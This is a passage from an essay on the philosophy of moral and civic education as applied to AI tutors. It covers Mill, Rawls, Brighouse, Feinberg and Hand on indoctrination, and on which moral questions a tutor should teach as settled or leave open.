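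Mill's worry that state education makes people alike seems to apply even more to a single national AI tutor than to a national school system, because one tutor would remove much of the variation between teachers. Tailoring lessons to each child would not restore that variation, since the tutor could use football examples with one child and Bible stories with another and still lead both to the same conclusion.

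Mill's remedy of competing experiments is harder to apply to AI, because he could assume that private schools would differ. Ten companies that build tutors on the same language model might all sell tutors with the same leanings. A government that wanted competing experiments would have to look at the underlying models as well as the number of suppliers. Mill's proposal for examinations is easier to apply, because a state can require pupils to know the arguments for and against a monarchy without running the tutor that teaches them.

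### Reasonable disagreement and manufactured consent

The American political philosopher John Rawls based his objection on what citizens owe one another. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that reasonable disagreement about how to live normally results when people think freely. Elizabeth Edenberg explains in *Civic Education: Political or Comprehensive?* that he traced this disagreement to the "burdens of judgment", which can lead conscientious people to weigh the same evidence differently. Under his principle of legitimacy, a state may use its power only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse.

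If a government ordered every AI tutor to teach that the best life is one of public service, a nun in an enclosed order, a novelist and a stay-at-home mother might all disagree without having reasoned badly. Yet the government would use their taxes to teach this view to children. Insisting that the view is true gives them no reason to accept the state's choice, because supporters of every rival doctrine believe the same about theirs.

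Rawls still left room for a civic minimum. He wanted children to learn their constitutional rights so that they would know, for example, that leaving a religion is not a crime. Brighouse (1998), in *Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy*, raises a problem that affects even this kind of teaching:

1. A liberal state needs the free consent of its citizens as well as just laws.
2. Consent is not free if the state produces it by means that have nothing to do with whether its institutions deserve support, such as putting a loyalty drug in the water supply.
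3. Civic education teaches children to value the state's institutions before they can judge them.
4. If they approve of those institutions as adults, their approval is therefore weak evidence that they would have consented freely.

The more effectively a state teaches its endorsed framework, the weaker students' approval becomes as evidence of the state's legitimacy. China's new politics textbooks made students trust officials more and see the country as more democratic. If the government cited these attitudes as proof of its legitimacy, it would be citing views that its own textbooks had partly produced.

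Brighouse objects to Galston's plan to teach a noble, simplified national history because it misleads the people whose consent the state wants. He also criticises Gutmann, who thinks children should learn to be repelled by bigotry before they learn the reasons against it. Brighouse accepts that young children must absorb some values before they can reflect on them, but he says Gutmann equips pupils to question the values behind democratic authority without encouraging them to do so. Abolishing civics lessons would not solve the problem, because states also build loyalty through national holidays, official histories and even the rights they guarantee.

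Schouten (2018) gives the best reply in *Political liberalism and autonomy education*, arguing that some protections are legitimate whether or not citizens actually consent to them. Freedom of conscience is one such protection. Everyone has an interest in living by their own deepest values, so the state may protect this freedom even if most voters would abolish it. If lessons lead pupils to approve of the freedom, their approval counts for less, but the state's justification for protecting it doesn't depend on that approval.

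This works for a short list of basic liberties, but not for loyalty to a governing party or support for a particular tax system. Nor can a state that denies its citizens those liberties rely on it. An endorsed framework can therefore meet Brighouse's objection if it is short and schools encourage pupils to examine it critically, which is his own condition for allowing civic education.

An AI tutor could make manufactured consent easier to produce and harder to detect. It can answer each of a pupil's doubts in private with an argument chosen for her, and years later she might not know whether the arguments had convinced her or just worn her down.

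The same technology could also support the kind of education Brighouse wants. He recommends critical history that shows how hard it is to establish facts and motives, and he wants pupils to study rival ideologies, including some that are not liberal. Whichever system their country has, pupils should know both the case for capitalism and the socialist criticisms of it. An AI tutor could explain either side to a pupil whose teacher had no time or knew only one.

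### Why Brighouse accepts education for autonomy

Brighouse objects to a state that shapes its citizens' loyalties, but he wants it to ensure that children can learn to think for themselves. He sees no contradiction because he bases this requirement on what adults owe children, not on what the state needs. In his view, justice requires that every child have a real opportunity to live well, and living well requires a way of life that is good and that the person endorses "from the inside". Children who grow up in a way of life that is bad, or in one that is good but does not suit them, need a way to compare it with the alternatives. Brighouse thinks rational reflection is the most reliable method, though it can fail.

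He would teach pupils to recognise bad arguments and to understand religious, nonreligious and antireligious ethical views in some detail. They would also study how people have converted to a religion, lost their faith or reasoned their way out of a moral position. A woman who became a socialist because of her grandmother's stories could remain one, but she would have the skills to test socialism against other ideologies. If it passed that test, she would hold it autonomously.

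Brighouse wants schools to make autonomy possible, not to persuade pupils to live autonomously, just as a Latin class teaches Latin without requiring anyone to use it afterwards. Critics doubt that this difference matters much in practice. Galston, whom Schouten quotes, says any argument from autonomy "takes sides in the ongoing struggle between reason and faith". Parents who believe their child should accept God's word on trust may see lessons in comparing religions as teaching a rival creed. Schouten notes that spending scarce public money on these skills at least suggests they are valuable. Brighouse concedes that it is hard to teach a sport without conveying that it is worth playing.

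He argues that his claim is about knowledge, not morality. In his view, rational evaluation is a more reliable way to discover a good life than other methods, and state neutrality rules out only controversial moral claims. This defence is unconvincing because the idea that revelation is more reliable than reflection is central to some believers' way of life, so a state that assumes the opposite is not neutral.

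The critics are right that autonomy is an endorsed value, but this does not settle whether the state should endorse it. Brighouse argues more convincingly that a child's interest in being able to judge for herself can outweigh her parents' objections, even if the state then loses their consent. Unlike most endorsed values, autonomy also enables a pupil to reject what the state teaches.

An AI tutor could provide only part of this education. Brighouse wants people who hold particular moral views to speak to pupils in class, and he quotes Mill's advice to hear arguments "from persons who actually believe them". A tutor can set out the case for Islam or atheism, but the pupil would not have met a Muslim or an atheist who could tell her what it is like to live that way.

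### A child's right to an open future

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg described the child's interest as a right. Adults have rights that young children cannot yet exercise, such as the right to choose a religion, and Feinberg thought others should hold these rights in trust until the child grows up. Bandman's essay *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) recounts one of his examples, in which someone who cuts off a baby's legs violates its future right to walk, even though the baby cannot walk yet.

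Feinberg applied the idea to parents, including the Amish, a Christian community that limits its contact with the modern world. Extending it to the state is an inference, but a fairly natural one. If a government raises children so that they can take only one religion or one kind of politics seriously, it makes choices that belong to the adults they will become.

The philosopher Kyla Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, interprets Feinberg as asking whether options seem "live" to a child, meaning that the child can imagine choosing them. By this standard, a tutor could close off an option while describing it accurately, for instance by giving correct facts about monasteries but always writing about monks in the past tense.

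One difficulty with a right to an open future is that every upbringing closes some options. A child who spends every evening training as a dancer will probably not become a concert pianist, and nobody can raise a child to find Islam and atheism equally natural. The right therefore cannot require adults to keep every option open, and someone has to decide which ones matter. Millum, in *No right to an open future*, finds no compelling argument for a distinctive right. He thinks the sound claims people make in its name rest on the child's interests or on other, less controversial rights. If so, Feinberg's argument adds little to Brighouse's.

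This argument can also support an endorsed framework. If a closed community hides other ways of life from its children, a state that teaches them they are free to leave gives them more options. The argument counts heavily against a comprehensive doctrine but may support a civic minimum.

Tailoring lessons to a child could narrow the child's future without anyone intending it. A tutor that knows a girl enjoys looking after her brothers might draw its examples from nursing and motherhood for years, and her parents might never see what it showed other children. But being able to talk to a tutor in private could help some children. Brighouse suggests that gay teenagers in America attempt suicide at a much higher rate than other teenagers partly because many know no happy gay adults. A boy in that position might ask a tutor a question he would never ask in class.

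### When the state is wrong

Governments have taught children values that later generations found appalling. If every school uses the same framework, pupils are less likely to encounter a rival view that would help them criticise it. Those pupils later become the voters, teachers and officials who would have to correct any mistake in the framework, so the mistake may last much longer.

Murphy gives examples from American schoolbooks. A 1796 text told children that beavers were ten times better than Native Americans at building homes and public works. After many Irish Catholics arrived in the 1840s and 1850s, textbooks attacked Catholicism as a form of paganism. Later books taught that non-Anglo-Saxon peoples were permanently inferior. During the First World War, many states outlawed teaching anything disloyal, including the German language.

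These examples also complicate the argument, because the same prejudices spread widely in American schoolbooks even though many people wrote them and the country had no national curriculum. Having many sources of teaching does not guarantee that any of them will be right, but it makes it easier for people to set up an alternative, as American Catholics did when they built their own schools.

Political leaders can capture an endorsed framework even in a democracy. Thomas Jefferson promised that the University of Virginia would follow the truth wherever it led. Yet according to Murphy, he spent two decades promoting a censored edition of David Hume's *History of England* because he feared that Hume's conservative politics would corrupt students. He and James Madison also got the university's board to prescribe political texts, and they worked to appoint only professors who shared their reading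 of the American constitution.

A defender can reply that companies, churches and parents pass on prejudices too, and that a published framework at least gives critics something specific to criticize. If the framework also protects free speech and teaches pupils to question the government, people have a way to correct its mistakes. This is a good defense of a framework like Gutmann's, but it fails for one that treats criticism as disloyalty. Jefferson's example suggests that even sincere supporters of free inquiry can end up with such a framework.

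With an AI tutor, a ministry could introduce a false account of a war into every classroom overnight. It could also correct one that quickly, while a bad textbook might stay in use for a decade. Historians know what American children read in 1796 because copies of the books survive. A tutor's answers disappear unless someone saves them, so permanent records that outsiders can inspect would matter more for a tutor than for a textbook.

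### Murphy's case against civic schooling

Murphy distinguishes between civic knowledge (such as how a parliament works), civic skills (such as debating), and civic virtue, which also requires the right motives. He thinks schools can teach some of the knowledge but are very bad at instilling the motives.

One argument against a single endorsed framework is that lessons may do little to change students' values. The evidence cited here is mainly American. A 1968 study by Kenneth Langton and M. Kent Jennings found that high school civics courses had very little effect on political knowledge or values. Thirty years later, Richard Niemi and Jane Junn found that some courses improved knowledge, especially if students had taken them recently and they covered many topics and current events. Even these courses had almost no effect on attitudes. A curriculum that another team designed to increase tolerance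 made many students more tolerant but some dramatically less so. By contrast, people with more years of schooling tended to be more tolerant whatever they were taught, even in communist Hungary.

The Chinese textbook study counts against his general claim. The American results may still be a fair guide to a single civics course in a country where pupils hear many other views, but they are a poor guide to a whole curriculum backed by a national exam.

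Murphy also objects to civic teaching regardless of whether it works. He thinks the proper moral purpose of a school is to teach intellectual virtue, meaning care, humility, courage and honesty in the search for truth. He argues that civic aims corrupt this search because teachers start to choose facts and stories for the attitudes they produce. For example, he objects to an English reading series used in Tennessee because the publishers and schools valued its stories for promoting tolerance and not for the quality of their writing. He adds that pupils regard civic virtue as irrelevant if schools teach it separately, but that mixing it into English and history distorts those subjects.

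Murphy agrees that intellectual virtues are values, so his ideal school also endorses some values. He disagrees with supporters of a civic minimum about how much a school should endorse. Civic aims do not always require distortion. An accurate history of slavery, for example, gives pupils strong reasons to condemn it. Murphy's objection succeeds against a framework that depends on a flattering national story, but not against one that pupils can accept while knowing the facts.

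In a brief passage on computers, he writes that they are good at conveying information and coaching skills, but that pupils learn to love knowledge through affection for a human teacher and a desire to be like that person. If he is right, an AI tutor would be worse than a good teacher at instilling any virtue. But it would be better at working a civic message into every subject, which is what he fears most. A teacher who added a moral to each algebra problem would soon tire of it or be laughed at by the class, but a system prompt can instruct an AI tutor to add one every time.

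### Is pluralism also an imposed framework?

Defenders of endorsement can argue that several of these objections also apply to pluralistic education. A government that orders every tutor to present a range of views has also imposed one approach to values on every child. That approach treats moral and religious beliefs as things to compare and judge, and many families do not see them that way.

In *Moral Education in the Liberal State*, Ebels-Duggan describes four kinds of school. One teaches the parents' worldview and hides the others, one teaches it as true but also explains its rivals, one presents many views neutrally, and one teaches a view that the state has chosen. She says neutral presentation, which many liberals favour, is "not a genuine possibility" because any education leads children to value some things more than others, and some reasonable parents will object to the result.

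Ebels-Duggan's main example is *Mozert v. Hawkins*, the court case over a reading series used in Tennessee schools. The school board adopted the series in the early 1980s partly to show children various ways of life, and a group of Christian parents asked to withdraw their children from the lessons. Gutmann thought the parents objected to any exposure to other beliefs. Ebels-Duggan thinks their best objection was to treating their religion as one option among several. Devout parents could make this objection and still accept lessons about other religions, because exposing children to a view does not require neutrality about it. Adults can teach children about racism, for example, without presenting it as an option. She concludes that parents should have considerable freedom to choose the worldview in which their children are educated.

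Pluralists can answer by distinguishing a doctrine from a procedure. A government that teaches a doctrine as correct has to argue that it is true, for example that God exists. In pluralistic value education, pupils follow a procedure: they hear the main views, give reasons and reach their own conclusions. To justify this, the government needs only reasons that people with different doctrines can share. They will live under the same laws and vote on one another's rights, and none of them wants the state to teach someone else's creed to their children. People who disagree about almost everything else can also want a court to hear both sides before deciding which is right. Edenberg reports that Macedo defends civic education on similar grounds, as neutral in its justification though not in its effects, and thinks this is the only neutrality anyone should expect.

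Teaching children a political framework can greatly affect their other beliefs. Rawls conceded that teaching them his political ideas might lead some to a comprehensive liberal outlook, even though the state did not intend it. Gutmann and Callan think political and comprehensive liberal education have much the same results in practice. A pupil who learns that careful people disagree about justice will probably notice that they also disagree about her church. Edenberg would reduce the demands on believers by leaving out one of Rawls's lessons, that political power is legitimate only when citizens justify it with reasons others can accept. She would still teach pupils to respect one another as equals and to recognise reasonable disagreement, which is the part that most worries the religious families Callan discusses.

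The procedure also reflects particular values. Someone has to choose which views to include, and a tutor that presents three positions on euthanasia implies that a fourth is not worth hearing. The procedure assumes that citizens are equals and that a reason matters more than the rank of the person who gives it. A supporter of hereditary castes or of rule by priests would reject both assumptions.

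So the distinction holds for how a government justifies its policy, but only partly for what the policy does to pupils. Pluralism is not neutral, and its defenders should stop claiming that it is, but it still leaves pupils more freedom than a comprehensive doctrine does. After a pluralistic lesson on whether God exists, a pupil can believe, disbelieve or remain undecided without being marked wrong. She can also ask why she should compare religions at all, and the tutor should then give her the best case for accepting a faith on trust.

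Mill's objection to uniformity applies even to a pluralistic tutor. If one model gave every child in a country the same summary of three positions on euthanasia, they would all get the same idea of what the debate is about, and whoever chose the positions could leave out an inconvenient fourth. Mill's distinction between requiring education and providing it suggests a way to reduce this risk. A government could let universities, religious groups and companies build competing tutors, and require every tutor to present the main views fairly.

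## Which moral questions should a tutor settle, and which should it leave open?

Requiring tutors to present the main views fairly makes sense only for questions that have more than one defensible answer. Few parents would want a tutor to give a six-year-old the case for and against biting her brother, or to tell her which party to support when she grows up. Many philosophers of education therefore take a middle position, in which schools teach some moral standards as correct and leave other questions open, though they disagree about which questions to leave open.

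A tutor does harm if it treats an open question as settled, because it pushes pupils towards a conclusion that the arguments do not require, or if it treats a settled question as open, because it makes indefensible views look respectable. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, asks whether the existence of neo-Nazis means that schools should teach racial supremacy as an open question. Almost everyone says no, but to explain why, people need a test that separates settled questions from open ones.

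### Four tests for an open question

Under the behavioural criterion, which Charles Bailey proposed in 1971, a question is controversial if a number of people in fact disagree about it. A school could apply this test with an opinion poll, but some people deny that the Holocaust happened, so the test would make whether it happened a fit subject for debate. In 2014, eighth-graders in California received an assignment on whether the Holocaust took place or was propaganda for political and financial gain.

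Under Robert Dearden's epistemic criterion, from 1981, a question is open if people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason, regardless of how many people disagree. Dearden used "reason" to mean the knowledge, standards of evidence and methods of checking that people have developed so far, so an open question can later be settled. For example, people once had good grounds to disagree about the far side of the moon, and on many points they no longer do. The British philosopher Michael Hand, the criterion's best-known defender, argues that a teacher who stays neutral wherever people disagree teaches pupils that agreement, not evidence, makes a belief worth holding.

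Under the political criterion, a school teaches an answer as correct if it follows from the public values of a liberal democracy, such as equality and basic freedoms, and leaves everything else open. This is close to Rawls's view that a state should not rely on doctrines its citizens can reasonably reject. Hand objects that a school using this test instils liberal values through the state's authority rather than by giving reasons for them. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, argues that the considerations behind the criterion support dropping it and teaching claims that are well established and important.

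The American education researchers Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy prefer a political test, under which a question is open if people are fighting over it in legislatures, courts or election campaigns. They reason that pupils will have to take part in those fights even if some of the positions are irrational. Several teachers in their study wanted to treat the question of same-sex marriage as settled in its favour, and compared opposition to it with racism. Bertucio points out that opponents of same-sex marriage saw closing the question as taking a side in the dispute. The weakness of the test is that a party can reopen almost any question by campaigning on it.

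The table applies the tests to four statements in a present-day democracy. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions, and some are debatable.

| Statement | Do people disagree? | Can reason support both sides? | Do public values leave it open? | Is it a live political dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bullying is wrong" | Settled: almost nobody disagrees | Settled: the harm is a decisive reason | Settled by equal respect | Settled: no party defends bullying |
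| "Eating meat is wrong" | Open | Probably open, though some philosophers think the arguments settle it | Open: equality between citizens does not decide how to treat animals | Unclear: few politicians propose a ban, but many argue about farming laws |
| "Slavery was wrong" | Settled now, open in 1850 | Settled | Settled by civic equality | Settled now, open in 1850 |
| "The voting age should be 16" | Open | Open | Open: democracy needs some age limit but does not fix the number | Open where politicians are debating a change |

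All four tests lead to the same answer on bullying, but this agreement shows little, because the word "bullying" already implies a judgement and hardly anyone would defend it. A pupil is more likely to ask whether leaving one girl out of a group chat counts as bullying, and none of the tests helps much with that question.

Tests that depend on what people happen to think can leave open moral questions that should be settled. In Virginia in the 1850s, a tutor that followed either the behavioural criterion or Hess and McAvoy's would have presented both sides of the debate over slavery. Bertucio thinks Dearden's test has a similar flaw, because it defines reason by the standards of a particular society and so cannot show that the whole society reasons badly. The test still works if it covers all the arguments available at the time, not only those most people accepted. Abolitionists and enslaved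 people had already made the case against slavery.

What the voting age should be is an open question under every test in most countries. But in Austria, where sixteen-year-olds have voted in national elections since 2007, it might now count as settled under Hess and McAvoy's test, although the arguments on each side are the same as elsewhere.

### How Hand justifies basic standards

The epistemic criterion tells a tutor to teach only what reason supports, so somebody has to show that reason supports any moral standards at all. Hand, in *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018), attempts this. He starts with three claims that are each plausible but hard to combine:

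1. Moral education aims to bring children to accept moral standards and believe that they are justified.
2. Reasonable people disagree about what morality requires and why.
3. Teaching a standard as justified when people reasonably disagree about it is indoctrination.

Together, these two claims seem to imply that schools must either indoctrinate children or give up on moral education. Hand avoids this choice by limiting the second claim. He says there is reasonable disagreement about much of morality, but a decisive argument supports some basic standards.

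Hand gives the full argument in a chapter of the book and summarises it in *Moral education and indoctrination* (2018), a reply to two critics. A person subscribes to a standard if she intends to keep it, habitually does so, and feels bad when she fails. She may subscribe to a standard of getting up at six every day without thinking it has anything to do with morality. It becomes a moral standard if she also wants everybody else to get up at six and supports some penalty for those who don't. Hand thinks we should insist on a sound justification for moral standards because they make demands on other people.

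He finds one in three permanent facts about human life:

1. People are roughly equal in strength and intelligence, so nobody can safely ignore the aggression of others.
2. People have limited sympathy. They care about strangers, but less than they care about themselves and their families.
3. Resources are moderately scarce, so people compete for them.
4. Human groups therefore tend towards conflict and failures of cooperation. Hand, following the philosopher David Copp, calls this the "problem of sociality".
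5. Self-interest and sympathy often keep the peace, but not reliably.
6. The problem becomes manageable if nearly everyone holds themselves and each other to certain standards of conduct.
7. People who care about their own safety and that of others therefore have good reason to subscribe to those standards.

Suppose two farmers each need help with the harvest, and one farm's crop ripens a week before the other's. The farmer who helps first gets nothing if his neighbour then stays at home. If neither trusts the other, both may lose part of their crop, even though each would gladly have traded a week's work. A shared rule that people must keep their promises, and are blamed if they don't, gives each farmer a reason to trust the other.

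The argument supports bans on killing, harming, stealing, extortion, lying and cheating, and duties to treat others fairly, keep promises and help people in need. It is meant to work for everyone because it starts from things nearly everyone wants, such as staying alive and enjoying what they have worked for. A Muslim and an atheist can both accept it, and each can have further reasons.

The philosopher John White imagines a clever pupil who agrees that society would collapse if everyone stole, but points out that it won't collapse if she takes some sweets from the newsagent. Hand replies that the argument gives her a reason to become someone who doesn't steal, not a calculation to repeat each time she could. He also gives three answers to the free-rider, who only pretends to accept moral standards: her strategy fails if everyone adopts it, keeping up the pretence in front of friends and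 family for a lifetime is hard, and most people care at least somewhat about those they would hurt.

Hand relies most on the last answer, which limits what he has shown, because someone with no sympathy and a talent for deceit might still do better by cheating. Hand accepts that his argument applies to human beings as they are, so "everyone" means people with ordinary feelings.

### Why directive teaching need not indoctrinate

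In *Moral education in the community of inquiry* (2020), Hand sorts moral standards into three groups and proposes a way to teach each. Justified standards, such as "do not cheat" and "keep your promises", have decisive reasons for them, and teachers should try to persuade pupils to accept them. Unjustified standards, such as bans on masturbation and homosexual acts, have decisive reasons against them, and teachers should try to persuade pupils to reject them. For controversial standards, such as "do not eat meat" and "vote in democratic elections", teachers should explain the arguments on each side and let pupils form their own views.

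Many parents would accept the moral standards Hand considers justified but strongly object to which ones he considers unjustified. A tutor that followed Hand would tell a child from a conservative religious family that the arguments against homosexual acts fail. On this point, schools that followed his theory would teach considerably more than a civic minimum.

He denies that any of this has to be indoctrination. When the evidence for a belief is decisive, a teacher can help pupils see it, so that they believe it because of the reasons and can change their minds if better reasons turn up. She will need some pressure or manipulation if the evidence is inconclusive, because reasoning alone cannot reliably get a class to accept the belief.

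A tutor can teach directively without lecturing. Hand compares this to a mathematics teacher who knows the answer to a problem and guides her pupils through the steps without stating the answer. An AI tutor could do the same with a pupil who asks why she shouldn't cheat if nobody will find out. It could ask what her own exam result would be worth if everyone cheated, then whether she would want a surgeon who had cheated. The tutor would be steering her towards a reason she can examine for herself.

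Hand calls a teacher directive if she intends to persuade. This definition is harder to apply to a machine, because it is unclear whether an AI tutor has intentions, and its developer's intentions may not match what it does. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, objects that under Hand's definition two teachers could behave identically and only one would be doing wrong. He looks for observable signs, such as marking an answer as incorrect, nodding or asserting that a claim is true. A school can check an AI tutor's records for such signs. A tutor that praises every essay against eating meat and asks for "more balance" in every essay in favour is teaching directively, regardless of its system prompt.

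### Does the argument support the standards?

Hand's approach is contractarian: it justifies moral rules by the benefits people gain when everyone follows them. Clayton and Stevens, in *The Poverty of Contractarian Moral Education*, point out that many of the most prominent moral philosophers of the last fifty years, including Rawls and Derek Parfit, reject contractarianism. If disagreement between sensible people makes a view controversial, Hand's own argument is controversial, and teaching it directively would be indoctrination.

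In *Moral education and the justification of basic moral standards* (2019), Hand answers that the test is whether the available evidence and arguments are compatible with more than one conclusion, not whether people disagree, since able people can disagree because some of them have made a mistake. He adds that he doesn't think all of morality is contractarian, only that one contractarian argument succeeds for a few basic standards. This makes his position consistent, but it also means that somebody has to judge the arguments before a tutor can classify a question, because counting how many philosophers take each side isn't enough.

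Clayton and Stevens also doubt that Hand can justify his ban on indoctrination. If the purpose of morality is to keep the peace, propaganda might serve it better than argument. Thomas Hobbes, an early contractarian, wanted the sovereign to decide which doctrines people could hear. Hand already lets adults use rewards and punishments to form children's habits before the children understand the reasons, so he needs to explain why adults may not form their beliefs the same way. He replies that indoctrination defeats the purpose of education and damages children's ability to think, which violates his basic standard against causing harm. The reply works if that harm is always serious enough to forbid indoctrination. But a government that cared only about order might accept the harm, and Hand's argument from peace and cooperation alone would not rule this out.

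The most damaging objection to Hand's argument concerns people who cannot help or hurt anyone else. A contract for mutual benefit offers little to people with severe disabilities, and nothing to people who will be born in three hundred years. Hand says that most weakness is partial or temporary and that sympathy covers much of the rest. He also argues that climate change already threatens us and our children, so we have ordinary reasons to act. He accepts that a standard that benefits only people in the distant future would need a different argument, and that schools should leave it open if there isn't one. So a tutor relying only on Hand's argument could not tell pupils that it is wrong to bury poison that will leak in a thousand years.

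D'Olimpio (2019), in *Moral education within the social contract*, attacks the premise of rough equality more broadly. She argues that social contracts have historically suited able-bodied, educated white men and excluded women, minorities and disabled people. She wants schools to cultivate compassion as well as teach rules. Hand agrees, but doubts that sympathy can extend far enough to replace the rules.

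Tillson applies a similar worry to slavery. A society that holds its slaves down by force, or persuades them to accept their position, might be peaceful and productive. If its members feel no sympathy for outsiders, they have no obvious reason to stop abusing them. Hand (*In defence of rational moral education*, 2019) calls these assumptions counterfactual. Rough equality means that no group can safely keep others down forever, and people are not consistently without sympathy. But slave societies have lasted for centuries, and their ruling families often lived in comfort. The conclusion that slavery was wrong is far more secure than this argument for it.

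Tillson also thinks Hand's list is too short. He argues that the harm done to animals is a decisive reason not to kill them for food, and that human enjoyment of the taste does not outweigh it. Hand replies that Tillson merely asserts that animals have the moral standing his argument needs. Hand says he would be happy for schools to teach vegetarianism as correct if someone produced a sound argument for it. The epistemic criterion was supposed to settle this kind of dispute, but Hand and Tillson, who both want schools to teach what reason supports, still disagree about whether eating meat is an open question.

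A tutor can avoid some of these problems by offering more than one reason. White describes a three-year-old, Jason, who pushes his little sister over. His mother points out that he has hurt her, and Jason can understand this without a theory of social cooperation. Prendergast (2025), in *On Justification in Moral Education*, defends this appeal to other people's wellbeing and recommends teaching several justifications for basic standards. She compares it to mathematics, where children learn to add without first learning what numbers ultimately are. On this approach, a tutor teaches firmly that slavery was wrong, points to the suffering and the denial of freedom, and lets older pupils argue about which reason is most fundamental.

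### The case for keeping the discussion open

Some teachers reject directive moral teaching even for basic standards. Philosophy for Children uses a method called the community of inquiry, in which pupils question one another's reasons while the teacher keeps the discussion in order. Matthew Lipman, who developed the method, wrote with two colleagues that using such a course to implant the teacher's values is "the destruction of philosophy".

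Hand thinks they confuse a teacher's personal convictions with her well-founded beliefs. He also thinks a settled question can be worth discussing, since pupils can spend a useful hour working out a mathematical proof that others found long ago. The question only needs to feel open to them. And a teacher is never just another member of the group, because she has a duty to help the pupils learn.

In *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry*, Sowey and Lockrobin accept much of this in principle but doubt that it works in a classroom. They argue that teachers will often mistake their own contested views for settled ones, and that a teacher working alone has no colleagues to correct her. Even if her argument is sound, pupils may accept it to please her. And once pupils suspect that the teacher has an answer in mind, they may stop believing that any discussion is real.

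All three worries apply to an AI tutor, some more strongly. It can keep producing arguments until a pupil gives in, and its fluency may impress her more than its reasons do. But a pupil may find it easier to disagree with a machine than with a teacher who will write her school report.

Sowey and Lockrobin's best example comes from an American history class discussing a freed slave who had taken his master's horse. One boy called it justified stealing. Another said the horse was pay for thirty years of unpaid work, which would mean taking it wasn't stealing. Everyone could accept that stealing is generally wrong and still disagree about what counts as stealing and whether there are exceptions. A teacher who steered the class towards "stealing is wrong" would have hidden that disagreement, which is the most interesting part of the problem.

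This example counts more against directive teaching of particular cases than against Hand's basic standards. Hand recognises that applying standards is an important part of moral education. In *Directing moral inquiry* (2020), he rejects the claims that all moral standards are controversial and that sorting them asks too much of teachers. *The role of directive moral teaching* (2020), by a writer of the primary ethics curriculum used in New South Wales, gives him some support from practice. It draws on lessons from that curriculum to argue that moral inquiry needs some directive teaching.

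### Between steering and stepping back

Other writers look for approaches between persuading pupils and staying silent. In *The Controversy Over Controversies*, Warnick and Spencer Smith (2014) argue for flexibility and for what they call soft-directive teaching, in which the teacher shares her view on a disputed question and gives her reasons, but makes clear that pupils are free to reach a different one. Hand replies that there is no third category, because a teacher either intends to persuade or does not. But he doesn't object to teachers revealing their opinions, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it seems.

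Soft-directive teaching has the advantage of honesty for human teachers, since pupils often guess what their teacher thinks anyway, but it suits an AI tutor less well. A pupil who hears that Ms Jones opposes a lower voting age learns what one adult thinks, and next year's teacher may think the opposite. If a national AI tutor shares "its" view, every pupil hears the same view, which probably results from training choices that nobody made with the voting age in mind.

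Maughn Gregory, another critic of Hand, defends procedurally directive teaching. According to Tillson, Gregory is suspicious of teaching that aims at any particular belief and wants teachers to concentrate on how people form and test beliefs. A tutor following Gregory would insist that a pupil give evidence, answer the best objection and avoid contradicting herself, but would not tell her what to conclude. This works well for the voting age but is risky for bullying, because a pupil can follow every rule of good discussion and still conclude that a classmate deserved to be bullied.

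Since 1976, German schools have worked with a compromise known as the Beutelsbach consensus, three principles that came out of a meeting of specialists in political education. Teachers must not overwhelm pupils with an opinion and so prevent them from forming their own judgement. They must present whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics as controversial in the classroom. Pupils should learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests in it, and to look for ways to influence it.

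The ban on overwhelming pupils is especially useful for AI tutors because it concerns pressure, which can be excessive even when the tutor is right. A tutor could break it by answering a pupil's one-line doubt about democracy with six paragraphs of rebuttal. The principle about controversy is less clear, because scholars and politicians do not always disagree about the same things. Politicians still argue about whether humans are warming the climate, long after scientists stopped. Education Next's *On Teaching Controversy* reviews a book that recommends following the experts in such cases and teaching pupils to respect how experts reach their conclusions. This advice does not resolve moral questions, because the public trusts no comparable group of moral experts.

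### Who classifies a question when the tutor is a machine?

A human teacher classifies moral questions as settled or open as they come up, usually without noticing. For an AI tutor, someone could write a fixed list, let the model classify each question, or give the decision to a public body. Long before schools had chatbots, Dearden noted that serious people may disagree about whether a question is controversial. He wondered whether to settle this by voting or by consulting experts, and what those people would be experts in.

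Parents can read a fixed list, but it works badly when it sorts topics instead of statements. If slavery is listed as settled, the tutor may refuse to discuss whether the freed man stole the horse, or whether governments should pay reparations. If immigration is listed as open, the tutor may give a "balanced" reply to a pupil who claims that immigrants are less than human. Entries also go out of date. Hand has called smacking children controversial, partly because he thought researchers had not shown it to be ineffective. The philosopher Doret de Ruyter replied that they had. Both relied on a research review from 2002, so anyone writing a list today would have to check newer studies, and someone would have to check again in ten years.

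A model that judges for itself can handle questions nobody predicted, and can distinguish "Was slavery wrong?" from "Was it wrong to take the horse?" But it learned from text in which some views are far more common than others. It may therefore apply something like the behavioural criterion without anyone choosing it, treating a question as open because many people argue about it online and as settled because few do. Waight and colleagues' retraining of Llama 2 suggests that state media can shift a model's judgement in this way. A model can also make the opposite mistake, presenting one side of a policy dispute as plain decency because most of the political writing it learned from took that side. It might also treat the same question as open in English and settled in Arabic.

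Asking the model to explain why it classified a question as open or settled lets a teacher check the argument, but the explanation may not reveal why the model gave that answer. A capable language model can write equally persuasive cases that meat-eating is an open question and that it isn't.

A public body could hear evidence, publish its reasons and consider appeals, but it would still reflect the opinions of its time. From 1988 to 2003, English law forbade local authorities to promote teaching in state schools that homosexuality was acceptable as a "pretended family relationship". On Hand's classification, Parliament was protecting an unjustified standard. A body under a government that punishes dissent could do much worse, by declaring the official account of a massacre settled or by declaring that whether the massacre happened is a matter of opinion. Bertucio fears that even without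 such pressure, the epistemic criterion will collapse into the behavioural one, because people share no standard for judging moral arguments and the majority or the loudest will decide. His fear is overstated for basic standards, on which people with very different philosophies agree, but realistic for anything beyond them.

Given these weaknesses, a public body independent of the government could keep a short list of settled moral statements, with reasons for each, and review it at fixed intervals. The tutor would teach those statements directly and treat other moral questions as open by default, including most questions about how a settled statement applies to a hard case. Teachers and parents could report answers that seemed wrong, and the body could correct the list or ask the supplier to correct the model.

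Leaving questions open by default fails pupils who need a firm answer to a question that isn't on the list. Tillson limits his version of the epistemic criterion to "momentous" claims, those where a false belief would have serious consequences, and thinks it would be immoral to leave pupils in error about them. A girl who asks whether her boyfriend is entitled to read her messages and hit her when he is angry should not get a survey of opinions. The body should therefore start its list with the questions on which a child could come to harm, even if other questions are easier to agree on.

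## Should parents choose the values of their child's tutor?

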